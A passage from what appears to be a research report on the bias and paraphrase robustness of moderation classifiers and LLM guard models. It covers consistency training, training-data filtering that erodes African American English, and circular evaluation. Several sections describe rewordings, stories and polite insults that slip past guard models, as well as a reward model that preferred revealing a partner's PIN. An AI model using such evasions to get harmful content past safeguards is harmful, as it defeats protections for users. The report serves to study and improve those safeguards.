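Achara and Chhabra found larger changes on comments about sexual orientation. A classifier may understand these comments less well, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

Comments about one group may flip more often because more of them scored near the threshold before rewording. Suppose that rewording moves every score up or down by at most 0.1, and that the threshold is 0.5. Only comments with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 can flip. If 20% of comments about gay people are in that range, compared with 10% of comments about women, the comments about gay people may flip twice as often, even though rewording affects the scores of both groups equally.

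A group's flip rate may also be higher because the classifier originally flagged more of the comments about that group. Suppose the paraphrases remove enough rudeness for half of the flagged comments about each group to pass, and no other decision changes. If the classifier flagged 40% of the comments about one group and 24% of those about another, the flip rates will be 20% and 12%. This explanation is plausible because OpenAI's largest gap in flag rates was for sexual orientation.

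An auditor could test both explanations by comparing flip rates only among comments that had similar scores before rewording. If comments about gay people still flipped more often, the auditor would need to check whether GPT-3.5 had changed their meaning more often too. GPT-3.5 might tone down comments about sexual orientation more than comments about taxes, and the difference would then come from GPT-3.5 rather than the classifier.

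### Rewording a chatbot's answers

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models on reworded chatbot answers, using a small and a large version of each of three open guard models: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1. The models received a prompt and an answer, with instructions to judge only the answer. The score is the probability that the answer is safe, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe.

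In one example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scores 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scores 0.41. The two sentences don't mean exactly the same thing, but both are harmless refusals and should get the same label. A chatbot that used the second wording could have its refusal blocked.

Such failures can be rare but severe. Pinneri and Louizos tested 19 alternative wordings of a refusal, written and checked by people. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 gave every wording an average score of about 0.96 or more across all prompts. But for 12 of the 19, the score after at least one prompt differed by more than 0.9 from the score for the original refusal. In those cases the prompt evidently affected the decision, even though the model was instructed to judge only the answer.

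For the main test, Pinneri and Louizos used texts based on ToxiGen, the set of machine-written sentences about minority groups that Hartmann and colleagues also used. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, was instructed to paraphrase each text while preserving its "original meaning and tone". Pinneri and Louizos kept the paraphrases that the same model then judged to have the same meaning as the original.

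They validated this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The judge accepted 301 pairs, of which 193 met the standard for "very similar", a precision of 64%. The paper also cites a precision of more than 90%, but the judge reached that only with a looser standard of similarity or a much stricter confidence requirement. With the stricter confidence requirement, it missed about 93% of the pairs that people considered very similar.

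The 64% figure probably understates the quality of the paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the validation pairs were very similar, and a model that is trying to paraphrase should produce a higher share. If four-fifths of its paraphrases kept their meaning, and the judge made errors at the same rates as in the validation, about 96% of the accepted paraphrases would have kept their meaning. The judge could do worse, though, because the same model wrote the paraphrases and may miss its own mistakes.

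### What counts as a flip

Pinneri and Louizos count an original text as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases per text. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, the chance that a text counts as flipped would be 5% with one paraphrase and about 40% with ten. Pinneri and Louizos's flip rates are therefore not comparable with OpenAI's figures for a single paraphrase.

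Of the original texts that the six guard models confidently rated unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less), 36% to 75% flipped to safe in at least one paraphrase. Of those confidently rated safe (0.75 or more), fewer than 1% flipped.

The unsafe groups may have been small, though. When Pinneri and Louizos divide the texts at 0.5 instead, the larger Llama Guard has a flip rate of 59.09% for texts first rated unsafe, which matches 13 out of 22. The actual counts could be multiples of these, but if there were only 22 texts, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

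Some of the flips may also have been correct, because a paraphrase can make a ToxiGen sentence less demeaning to the group it targets. This matters most for texts first rated unsafe, which flip most often.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of the same input. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) contrasts it with training that directly supervises a new target behaviour. Developers can apply consistency training to a model's output or to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

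Pinneri and Louizos apply it to the safety score. For each text, they collect the guard model's scores for the paraphrases and calculate a single target from them. They then train the model to bring every score closer to the target by minimising the average distance:

loss = (1/n) × Σ | pᵢ − target |

Here pᵢ is the score for paraphrase i, and n is the number of paraphrases. The method needs no human labels because the targets come from the model's own scores. Pinneri and Louizos train only a small number of added parameters, so training takes little compute.

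When a guard model is trained to give paraphrases the same score, the choice of target score can change its decisions. Suppose it gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, rating the first three unsafe. Training it towards the mean, 0.55, would teach it to call all five safe, while training it towards the median, 0.40, would teach it to call all five unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos propose a third target that depends on how lopsided the scores are. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.30. If a few score much lower than the rest, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile, slightly on the cautious side of the middle. They measure lopsidedness after converting the probabilities to log-odds, an unbounded scale that spreads out scores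 near 0 and 1.

The table gives the results with this third target. The flip rates are for texts that the guard model first rated below or above 0.5, and the accuracies were measured on BeaverTails, a separate set of chatbot answers with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Flips, first rated unsafe: before / after | Flips, first rated safe: before / after | Accuracy: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
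| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% / 36.8% | 1.3% / 2.9% | 68.7% / 72.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% / 50.0% | 0.5% / 1.6% | 72.5% / 74.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% / 46.8% | 4.3% / 3.6% | 79.9% / 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% / 65.4% | 1.5% / 2.3% | 80.8% / 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% / 33.8% | 0.8% / 3.6% | 48.0% / 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% / 35.7% | 1.1% / 1.8% | 47.7% / 49.1% |

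Accuracy rose for five of the six models and barely fell for the sixth. The average gain was about 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of about 2.5%. This is a good result for a method that uses no labels, and it makes it unlikely that the models became consistent merely by ignoring the text.

The flip rates are more mixed. After training, they fell in all six models for texts first rated unsafe but rose in five for texts first rated safe, so the overall effect depends on the share of texts first rated safe. If the smaller ShieldGemma first rated 20% of texts unsafe both before and after training, its overall flip rate would fall from 13.4% to 9.6%. If it first rated only 5% unsafe, as might happen in a chatbot with mostly ordinary users, the rate would rise from 4.0% to 5.1%.

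### How an average can improve while nothing changes

The paper's headline result, a 58% reduction in variability, doesn't show this drawback. It is based on averaging the flip rates of three groups: texts first rated confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. Each group has equal weight, however many texts it contains.

Pinneri and Louizos's own results best show why this average can mislead. They tried temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident models that moves every score towards 0.5 without taking any across it. For example, a score of 0.20 might become 0.43. Every text and paraphrase keeps its label at the 0.5 threshold, so temperature scaling can't prevent any flips. Yet the average flip rate for the six models fell from 36.1% to 21.1%, and for the larger ShieldGemma it fell from 29.8% to 1.1%.

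This happens because temperature scaling moves texts between the three groups. A text with a score of 0.20 starts in the confidently unsafe group and ends up in the ambiguous one. If texts that flip leave a small group and join a large one, the small group's flip rate falls sharply and the large one's barely rises. Pinneri and Louizos explain that the labels don't change, but they still describe temperature scaling as a way to improve consistency. Temperature scaling would make no difference to a developer who blocks everything below 0.5.

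Consistency training has a real effect on the labels, but it also changes which texts the model first rates unsafe. If the trained model rates more texts unsafe, and most of the new ones are clear cases, the flip rate among texts first rated unsafe can fall even if the old borderline texts are as unstable as before. Counting flips in the same set of texts before and after training would avoid this problem.

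### Good and bad reasons to become consistent

The table shows how training changed the larger Llama Guard's safety scores for three of the paper's examples.

| Original | Rewording | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot assist with that." | "Let's move on to another topic." | 0.96, then 0.72 | 0.94, then 0.93 |
| "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions." | "They should go back to their own country." | 0.50, then 0.02 | 0.19, then 0.06 |
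| "Don't let anyone in." | "Prevent any unauthorized access." | 0.21, then 0.90 | 0.12, then 0.44 |

The refusals turned out as intended. The second pair is more doubtful, because the original could come from a legal notice, while people often use the rewording as a taunt against immigrants. A guard model could reasonably score the two differently.

The two sentences in the third pair don't mean the same thing. "Unauthorized" implies that some people may enter, and the sentence containing it would be unremarkable in an IT manual. Llama Guard scored that sentence 0.90 before training and 0.44 afterwards, so the trained model would probably block a harmless instruction. This counts as an improvement by the paper's measure because both sentences now have the same label.

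Training also clearly improved a decision about a text demeaning a minority. Before training, Llama Guard gave a score of 0.26 to a statement that "mentally challenged" people should be kept apart from society, but 0.87 to a politer version that presented this as for their own good. After training, the scores were 0.09 and 0.25, so it rejected both. Moderation services often miss this kind of implicit hate speech, and consistency training might reduce the problem.

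Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that the models hadn't seen in training, including Shakespearean English, legal language and pirate talk. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe became less common in all six models, but flips from confidently safe to unsafe became more common in three, including the larger Granite Guardian, whose rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. So the training only partly helped with new styles, and it again made some models more likely to flag harmless text when it was reworded.

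### Consistent and wrong

A classifier that flags everything or nothing never changes its decision, so it gets the best possible flip rate, 0, just as it did with demographic parity.

A model can learn this shortcut during consistency training. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a medical model that answers yes-or-no questions about X-rays. When they rewarded it only for giving the same answer to reworded questions, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question. It was almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy fell to chance.

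They fixed this by adding a second term to the training loss that penalised wrong answers. On 158 questions, the flip rate then fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 82.3%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The added term requires correct answers, so the method loses the main advantage of training without labels.

Pinneri and Louizos found a milder form of the shortcut when they used the mean as their target. This often produced the fewest flips, but it did so by raising scores, so the models tended to call everything safe. They describe such a model as robust "in a trivial sense", and its accuracy on BeaverTails was lower than before training. Their third target avoided this loss of accuracy, but it didn't make a poor classifier accurate. By the paper's average, the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate of the six trained models, but its accuracy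 was 49.1%, no better than chance.

Consistency training doesn't always improve consistency. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) tried it on a classifier that sorts users' requests by purpose. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, changes small enough to be noise. On a harder dataset, where the classifier was rarely right, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%. The paper suggests that the classifier's ordinary training had already grouped similar requests together. The "paraphrases" also came from swapping, deleting and repeating words, which can change what a request means, so consistency training may have taught the classifier to ignore useful differences.

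High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested language models that judge the safety of other models' answers and found that those that agreed more closely with people weren't necessarily more resistant to superficial features of the text. Larger models weren't always more resistant either, and some models gave different verdicts when they judged the same text twice. A developer choosing a guardrail therefore has to measure accuracy and consistency separately.

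### Typos

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about a quarter of the words in real text messages depart from standard spelling. Some of these spellings are mistakes and others are deliberate abbreviations, and a moderation classifier has to handle both.

*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) measured how spelling changes affect two academic hate speech classifiers, using 3,000 tweets. When the researchers deleted 15% of the characters, the F1 score of an ordinary classifier based on the language model RoBERTa fell by 21 percentage points, to 76%. The score of their modified version fell by 19 points, to 80%.

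This is a severe test. If each character has a 15% chance of being deleted, more than half of five-letter words lose at least one letter. A 5% deletion rate would damage about 23% of them, which is closer to the rate of non-standard spelling in real messages. Some heavily damaged tweets may also be hard for people to read, and then the correct label is no longer obvious.

In the dialect audit by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, random typos barely changed the false positive rate of a small open filter. The two results are compatible, since the classifiers, texts and amounts of damage all differed. Outside moderation, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 general models work out what a user wants. Converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation made almost no difference, while the effect of typos varied widely between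 models. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typos as a newer model of the same size and family. A guardrail's score on clean text may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles messages with typos.

### Style and formatting

For changes of style, *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a better check on meaning than most of these studies. It tested whether the correct label stayed the same, which is what matters for moderation. A language model rewrote 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who couldn't see the original labels then labelled the rewritten answers. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% to 100% of the answers in each style.

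The table gives the error rates of four open classifiers on the original answers and on the same answers rewritten as stories. The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned language model released with the HarmBench safety benchmark.

| Classifier | FNR: original / story | FPR: original / story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% / 36% | 22% / 14% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 50% / 70% | 10% / 4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4% / 2% | 12% / 18% |
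| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% |

Three of the classifiers missed more harmful stories but also flagged fewer harmless ones, much as they would with a higher threshold. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful stories and flagged slightly more harmless ones. WildGuard's false negative rate rose sixfold, but its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it also flagged fewer harmless stories.

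With 50 harmful answers, each answer accounts for 2 percentage points, so WildGuard's increase comes from a net five answers and HarmBench's from twelve. HarmBench's increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The other styles mostly had smaller effects. Bullet points raised each classifier's accuracy by one or two answers out of 100, which is too few to show that formatting helps. The news style doubled HarmBench's false negative rate to 24% but changed the other three classifiers' rates by at most 2 points.

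### How many flips would happen anyway

Some classifiers, particularly large language models running on shared servers, can give different answers to exactly the same text. An auditor who doesn't allow for this will blame the rewording for changes in the decision that would have happened without it.

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guard models that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action, such as sending an email. They reworded the user's original request in six ways: one with typos, four in different styles written by a language model, and one paraphrased by a person. They also changed only the spacing as a placebo, and subtracted each guard's flip rate on the placebo from its flip rate on the rewordings.

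Comparison with the placebo, which changed only the spacing, made a large difference to some results. The open model gpt-oss-120b changed 14.9% of its decisions when given the human paraphrase, but it also changed 12.7% when given the placebo. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model's flip rate was more than 1.4 percentage points above its placebo rate. Among the models built to judge agents, ShieldAgent's flip rate was 3.5 points above its placebo rate, and AgentDoG's was 1.8 points above. Translating the request into other languages generally had a larger effect than rewording it in English.

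These small numbers don't show that guard models have become robust to paraphrase in general. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request and left the action being judged unchanged, whereas the audits of moderation services reworded the text being judged. A guard could therefore reach a decision without using the request. The strongest guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, apparently did this, since removing the request changed none of its decisions in 3,660 comparisons. Its flip rate after rewording was 0, as it would be for any classifier that didn't use the reworded part.

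Some styles also had effects that don't show in the averages. Long, polite requests lowered one small model's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. A company whose customers write in an unusually formal style could see more or fewer blocked actions than the average suggests, depending on which model it uses.

### Rewording the rules

A guard model that accepts a written policy can also change its decision when someone rewords the policy. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. Anthropic's Claude Haiku classified this as unsafe under a policy that used the words "must not", but as safe when the researchers replaced those words with "is prohibited from".

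The paper separates such unreasonable flips from explainable ones. In another case, an agent helps write a marketing email on the border between persuasion and deception. GPT-5.4 mini labelled it unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. This flip correctly reflects the change in rules, and people also disagreed about the case. Counting both kinds of flip in one rate would penalise a guard model for following its policy.

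Rewording a judge's instructions can change the results of a safety evaluation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had a Claude Sonnet model judge answers from six language models, using 12 versions of the instructions. For DeepSeek V3, one of the six, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the variation came from wording alone. Among instructions with the same structure and framing, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 10.8 percentage points across the six models.

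These are changes in flag rate, so the flip rates must be at least as high. At least 24.2% of DeepSeek's answers got different labels under the two most different sets of instructions, even though the answers were identical. A developer who edits a guard model's policy, for instance to permit reclaimed slurs, should therefore test a version that only rewords the old policy as well. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a change in the flag rate comes from the new rule or the new wording.

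## How classifier errors reach the language model

When a developer uses a moderation classifier to choose training data, a mistake by the classifier can change what a language model learns and how it behaves with people whose messages the classifier never processed. By contrast, a mistake in moderating a forum post affects only that post. Developers also use classifiers to evaluate finished models and to block users' prompts or models' answers.

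*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used Perspective to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

### What filtering achieves

Developers filter training data because doing so reduces harmful output. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text. They then trained the same kind of model on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. Each model continued each prompt 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

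| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found the filtered models' output less toxic, so the improvement is real. However, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of about the same size and found that removing toxic documents reduced toxic output but hurt performance on standard benchmarks.

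The strictest filter discarded 78% of C4, although only 0.6% of C4's documents had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. Perspective therefore rated nearly all the discarded documents as probably harmless. A threshold this low can remove ordinary texts in a dialect even when their scores are low. For example, if those texts score 0.07 and everyone else's score 0.03, the filter removes only the texts in the dialect.

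It is often hard to tell which products depend on such filters. Of 17 well-known models that Longpre and colleagues list, four were filtered for toxicity, and only Google's LaMDA used a classifier to do it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and finds that those for Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning mention toxicity classifiers. It also lists ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports don't mention a filtering strategy.

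### How a dialect loses its share of a corpus

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10,000 are in African American English (AAE). In both AAE and other text, 5% of documents are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of those. But it wrongly flags 25% of harmless AAE documents and 5% of other harmless documents. (These rates are invented, but they are close to those of one of the Twitter classifiers that Sap and colleagues tested.)

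| | AAE | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful documents removed | 400 | 39,600 |
| Harmless documents removed | 2,375 | 47,025 |
| Documents left | 7,225 | 903,375 |
| Share of the corpus, before / after | 1% / 0.79% | 99% / 99.21% |

If s is the dialect's original share, and k(A) and k(B) are the proportions of AAE and other text that survive the filter, then:

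new share = s × k(A) / [s × k(A) + (1 − s) × k(B)]

When the original share s is small, the share after filtering is roughly s × k(A) / k(B), here 1% × 0.7225 / 0.9125, or about 0.79%. With equal false positive rates, AAE's share would have stayed at 1%. Corpora usually pass through several filters, and their effects multiply. A second filter with the same effect on the remaining documents would reduce the share to about 0.63%.

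In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training corpora for AAE, using the dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets. AAE made up 0.0009% of documents in the most strictly filtered corpus, which keeps only educational pages, and between 0.007% and 0.18% in the others.

C4 exists both with and without a filter that drops every page containing a word from a list of banned words. Deas and colleagues found 447,032 AAE documents without the filter and 280,604 with it. The filter therefore removed about 37% of the AAE documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

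A word list is cruder than a moderation classifier, so Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English, including a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. But the comparison uses average scores, so it doesn't show how many documents each filter would remove at the threshold a developer would choose.

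All these figures also depend on a dialect model that works poorly on web pages. Three annotators who speak AAE checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents that the model rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So some of the "AAE" that the word list removed was probably not AAE.

The AAE that remains may not be a good sample of the dialect either. In the filtered version of C4, the annotators thought 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were posts in which companies imitated the dialect to sell things. A model can therefore be trained on too little AAE and also learn a poor imitation of it. Fairer filters would only partly fix this, since transcripts of natural conversation, which most of the filters favored over tweets and song lyrics, are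 scarce online even before filtering.

### Filtering text about people

Filters can also remove text that mentions a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this on web pages that name people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the people by gender and by whether their background was Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows how much each filter removed.

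| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Quality filter based on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Perspective removed almost nothing and treated the four groups almost equally, which is good evidence that not every toxicity filter erases minorities from a corpus. But this was an easy test, because a sentence that names a politician or a footballer needn't contain the words that raise Perspective's scores, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

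*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares mentions of transgender and cisgender people in web sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The word list had flagged 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones. The classifier trained on Jigsaw's data had flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, respectively, so it was no more likely to flag transgender mentions.

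These percentages are much higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the sample contains only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Each filter's rate also depends on how many of those sentences it flagged itself. If the word list is the main reason that sentences about transgender people are in the sample, its flag rate for them will be high there, even if it passes most such sentences on the web.

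Stranisci and colleagues selected 500 sentences, deliberately including many on which the filters disagreed. Two students read them and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. Because the sample was selected this way, that percentage isn't an estimate of how often filters are wrong.

### From missing text to a weaker model

A smaller share of the corpus matters only if the model ends up worse at handling that kind of text. Welbl and colleagues checked this for Perspective by measuring each finished model's loss:

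loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

A token is a word or part of a word, n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. If the loss rises by 0.17, the probability of the correct token falls, on a geometric average, to about 84% of its previous value, and if the loss rises by 0.9, it falls to about 41%.

Those increases in loss came from applying the strictest filter, the first on the documents Perspective scored least toxic and the second on those it scored most toxic. A developer wants the model to get worse at predicting toxic text, but filtering also raised the loss unevenly across demographic groups. Before filtering, the model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it was worse on text about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss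 of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase afterward. The loss on AAE tweets, already 5.53 against 4.77 for white-aligned tweets, also rose by more than the loss on white-aligned tweets.

This is about as close as the evidence comes to tracing one commercial classifier's errors into a finished model, but it doesn't show how much of the extra loss on AAE tweets those errors caused. AAE tweets may contain more swearing, in which case part of the extra loss comes from the filter removing text it was meant to remove. The strictest filter also left the model with less than a quarter of the documents, and that reduction alone could raise the loss on uncommon kinds of text. Training a model on a random 22% of C4 would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which documents the filter removed.

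### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuning set is usually much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so each false positive removes a larger share of the data. For example, a charity that wants a chatbot for gay teenagers might have 600 example conversations. A classifier could wrongly flag 90 of them, mostly ones in which a teenager repeats an insult from school. The charity could still train its chatbot on the other 510, but they would include few of the conversations the chatbot most needs to handle well.

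If OpenAI's own check uses the same model and thresholds as its public Moderation API, customers who had to use the API before fine-tuning can find the problem conversations in advance and reword them. Otherwise, conversations that pass the public check may still fail OpenAI's own.

The question will soon matter less for OpenAI's customers because OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose access in January. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a customer who discovers next spring that the screening removed the wrong examples will be able to keep using the model but not retrain it with OpenAI.

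Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested something close to this kind of screening. They used four methods to make OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 less toxic. One trained it further on news-site comments labelled non-toxic. The other three left the training data unchanged and used toxicity labels to steer the model's output or to choose the least toxic of ten attempts.

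Part of the evaluation used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in white-aligned English. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher is worse. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the white-aligned ones. With one steering method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Another method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

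Crowd workers also compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods made the output less toxic, but the continuations of AAE prompts were more likely to go off topic. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which associate AAE and minority identities with toxicity.

Xu and colleagues' result supports the general point that a model can inherit bias from toxicity labels. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite the paper when they argue that filtering with Perspective removes minority speech from training corpora. It doesn't show that, because Xu and colleagues filtered no pretraining data and used Perspective only to sort the test tweets.

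Many developers also train their language models with a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model learns to write the ones people prefer. A reward model can have the same blind spots as a moderation classifier. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. When software translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE), the models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average. In one case, a reward model preferred refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the request was in standard English, but preferred revealing it when the request was in AAE.

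All 17 reward models also scored standard English answers higher than their machine translations into AAE. This preference mostly disappeared on 2,365 pairs of texts where people wrote both versions. Nine models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the standard English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. The machine translations may have scored lower because they were unnatural. In an earlier study, AAE speakers rated the output of one of the two translation tools about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

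### When the filter is also the grader

Suppose a developer filters a model's training data with a classifier and then uses the same classifier to measure how toxic the model is. The classifier tends to wrongly flag text containing the word "gay" and misses polite insults. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 outputs from a model trained on the unfiltered data and 1,000 from a model trained on the filtered data.

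| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, flagged | 20 | 10 |
| Harmless sentences about gay people, flagged | 30 | 5 |
| Polite insults, not flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Measured toxicity | 5% | 1.5% |
| Share that is really harmful | 6% | 5% |

Measured toxicity falls by 70%, but harmful output falls by only a sixth. Most of the measured drop comes from the model no longer writing harmless sentences about gay people. Politely worded insults still get past the filter, and the toxicity test does not detect them either.

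Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. both used Perspective as a filter and as an evaluator. Welbl et al. chose it as their filter partly because it matched the automatic evaluation most closely. In a separate experiment, they filtered the model's output with a different classifier to avoid this overlap. But they trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, so it could still share some of Perspective's errors.

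"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" reports that, after strong filtering, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Some of this is expected, because false positives make up a larger share of flags when real toxicity is rare. But the errors weren't random, as 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who trusted the scores would respond by filtering even more strictly.

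Perspective's scores also showed a dialect gap that human ratings didn't. With the strictest filter, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned ones. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE prompts and 0.04 for white-aligned ones, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

Still, people and Perspective agreed about the main result, that filtering made the models less toxic. Circular evaluation can exaggerate progress without inventing it.

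How often this happens is unclear. The review's four categories of use total exactly the 223 papers it sorted, which suggests that each paper went into only one category. The counts of 29 and 61 therefore can't be used to work out how many researchers used Perspective both to filter and to grade the same model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature search.

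### Blocked prompts and answers

A guardrail can also affect a user by blocking a message, without changing the model. Small differences in false positive rates add up over a conversation. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of one person's harmless messages and 3% of another's, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 20 harmless messages is 18% for the first person and 46% for the second.

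Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on web sentences that the filters had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of the mentions of transgender people and 21.5% of the mentions of cisgender people, and the other two models showed gaps in the same direction. Because the sample contained only flagged sentences, none of them typed to a chatbot, these rates are weak evidence of how often a transgender user would be blocked.

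Haq and Saldías came closer to a real conversation by varying the information they gave two open chat models about the user. The models refused fewer requests when the instruction was in AAE but more when the user claimed to be a Black man, even though the task was the same. The test used only one synthetic instruction for each dialect, so the dialect effect may be specific to that wording. The refusals also came from the chat models themselves, and a separate guardrail might respond differently.

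To measure the effect on real users, a company would have to sample blocked messages from its own traffic and ask people who know the relevant dialects and communities which blocks were mistakes. It would also need to sample messages that got through, to find missed abuse.

The company couldn't have detected the problem from the model's loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a proportion ε of a model's texts can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a filter that accepts only 10% of 100-token texts, the limit is 0.023, so a filter could block every answer that mentions a female actor and barely raise the loss.

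## Thresholds, versions and documentation: what users and auditors can know

A company that samples its own traffic can measure how often its guardrail makes mistakes. But the result applies only to the threshold it chose and the classifier version it used, and some vendors change the version without telling anyone.

### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a classifier scores ten comments about each of two groups. It gives every comment about group B a score 0.2 higher than the matching comment about group A, perhaps because it reacts to B's name. (The scores are invented.)

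| | Harmless comments | Harmful comments |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Group B | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

The error rates depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Group A (FPR / FNR) | Group B (FPR / FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% / 20% | 60% / 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% / 60% | 20% / 20% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags three harmless comments about B and only one about A. With a threshold of 0.7, it no longer flags two of the harmless comments about B, but it misses three of the five attacks on A. The scores are as biased as before, but the bias now mainly harms people in group A, who are left unprotected, instead of people who talk harmlessly about group B.

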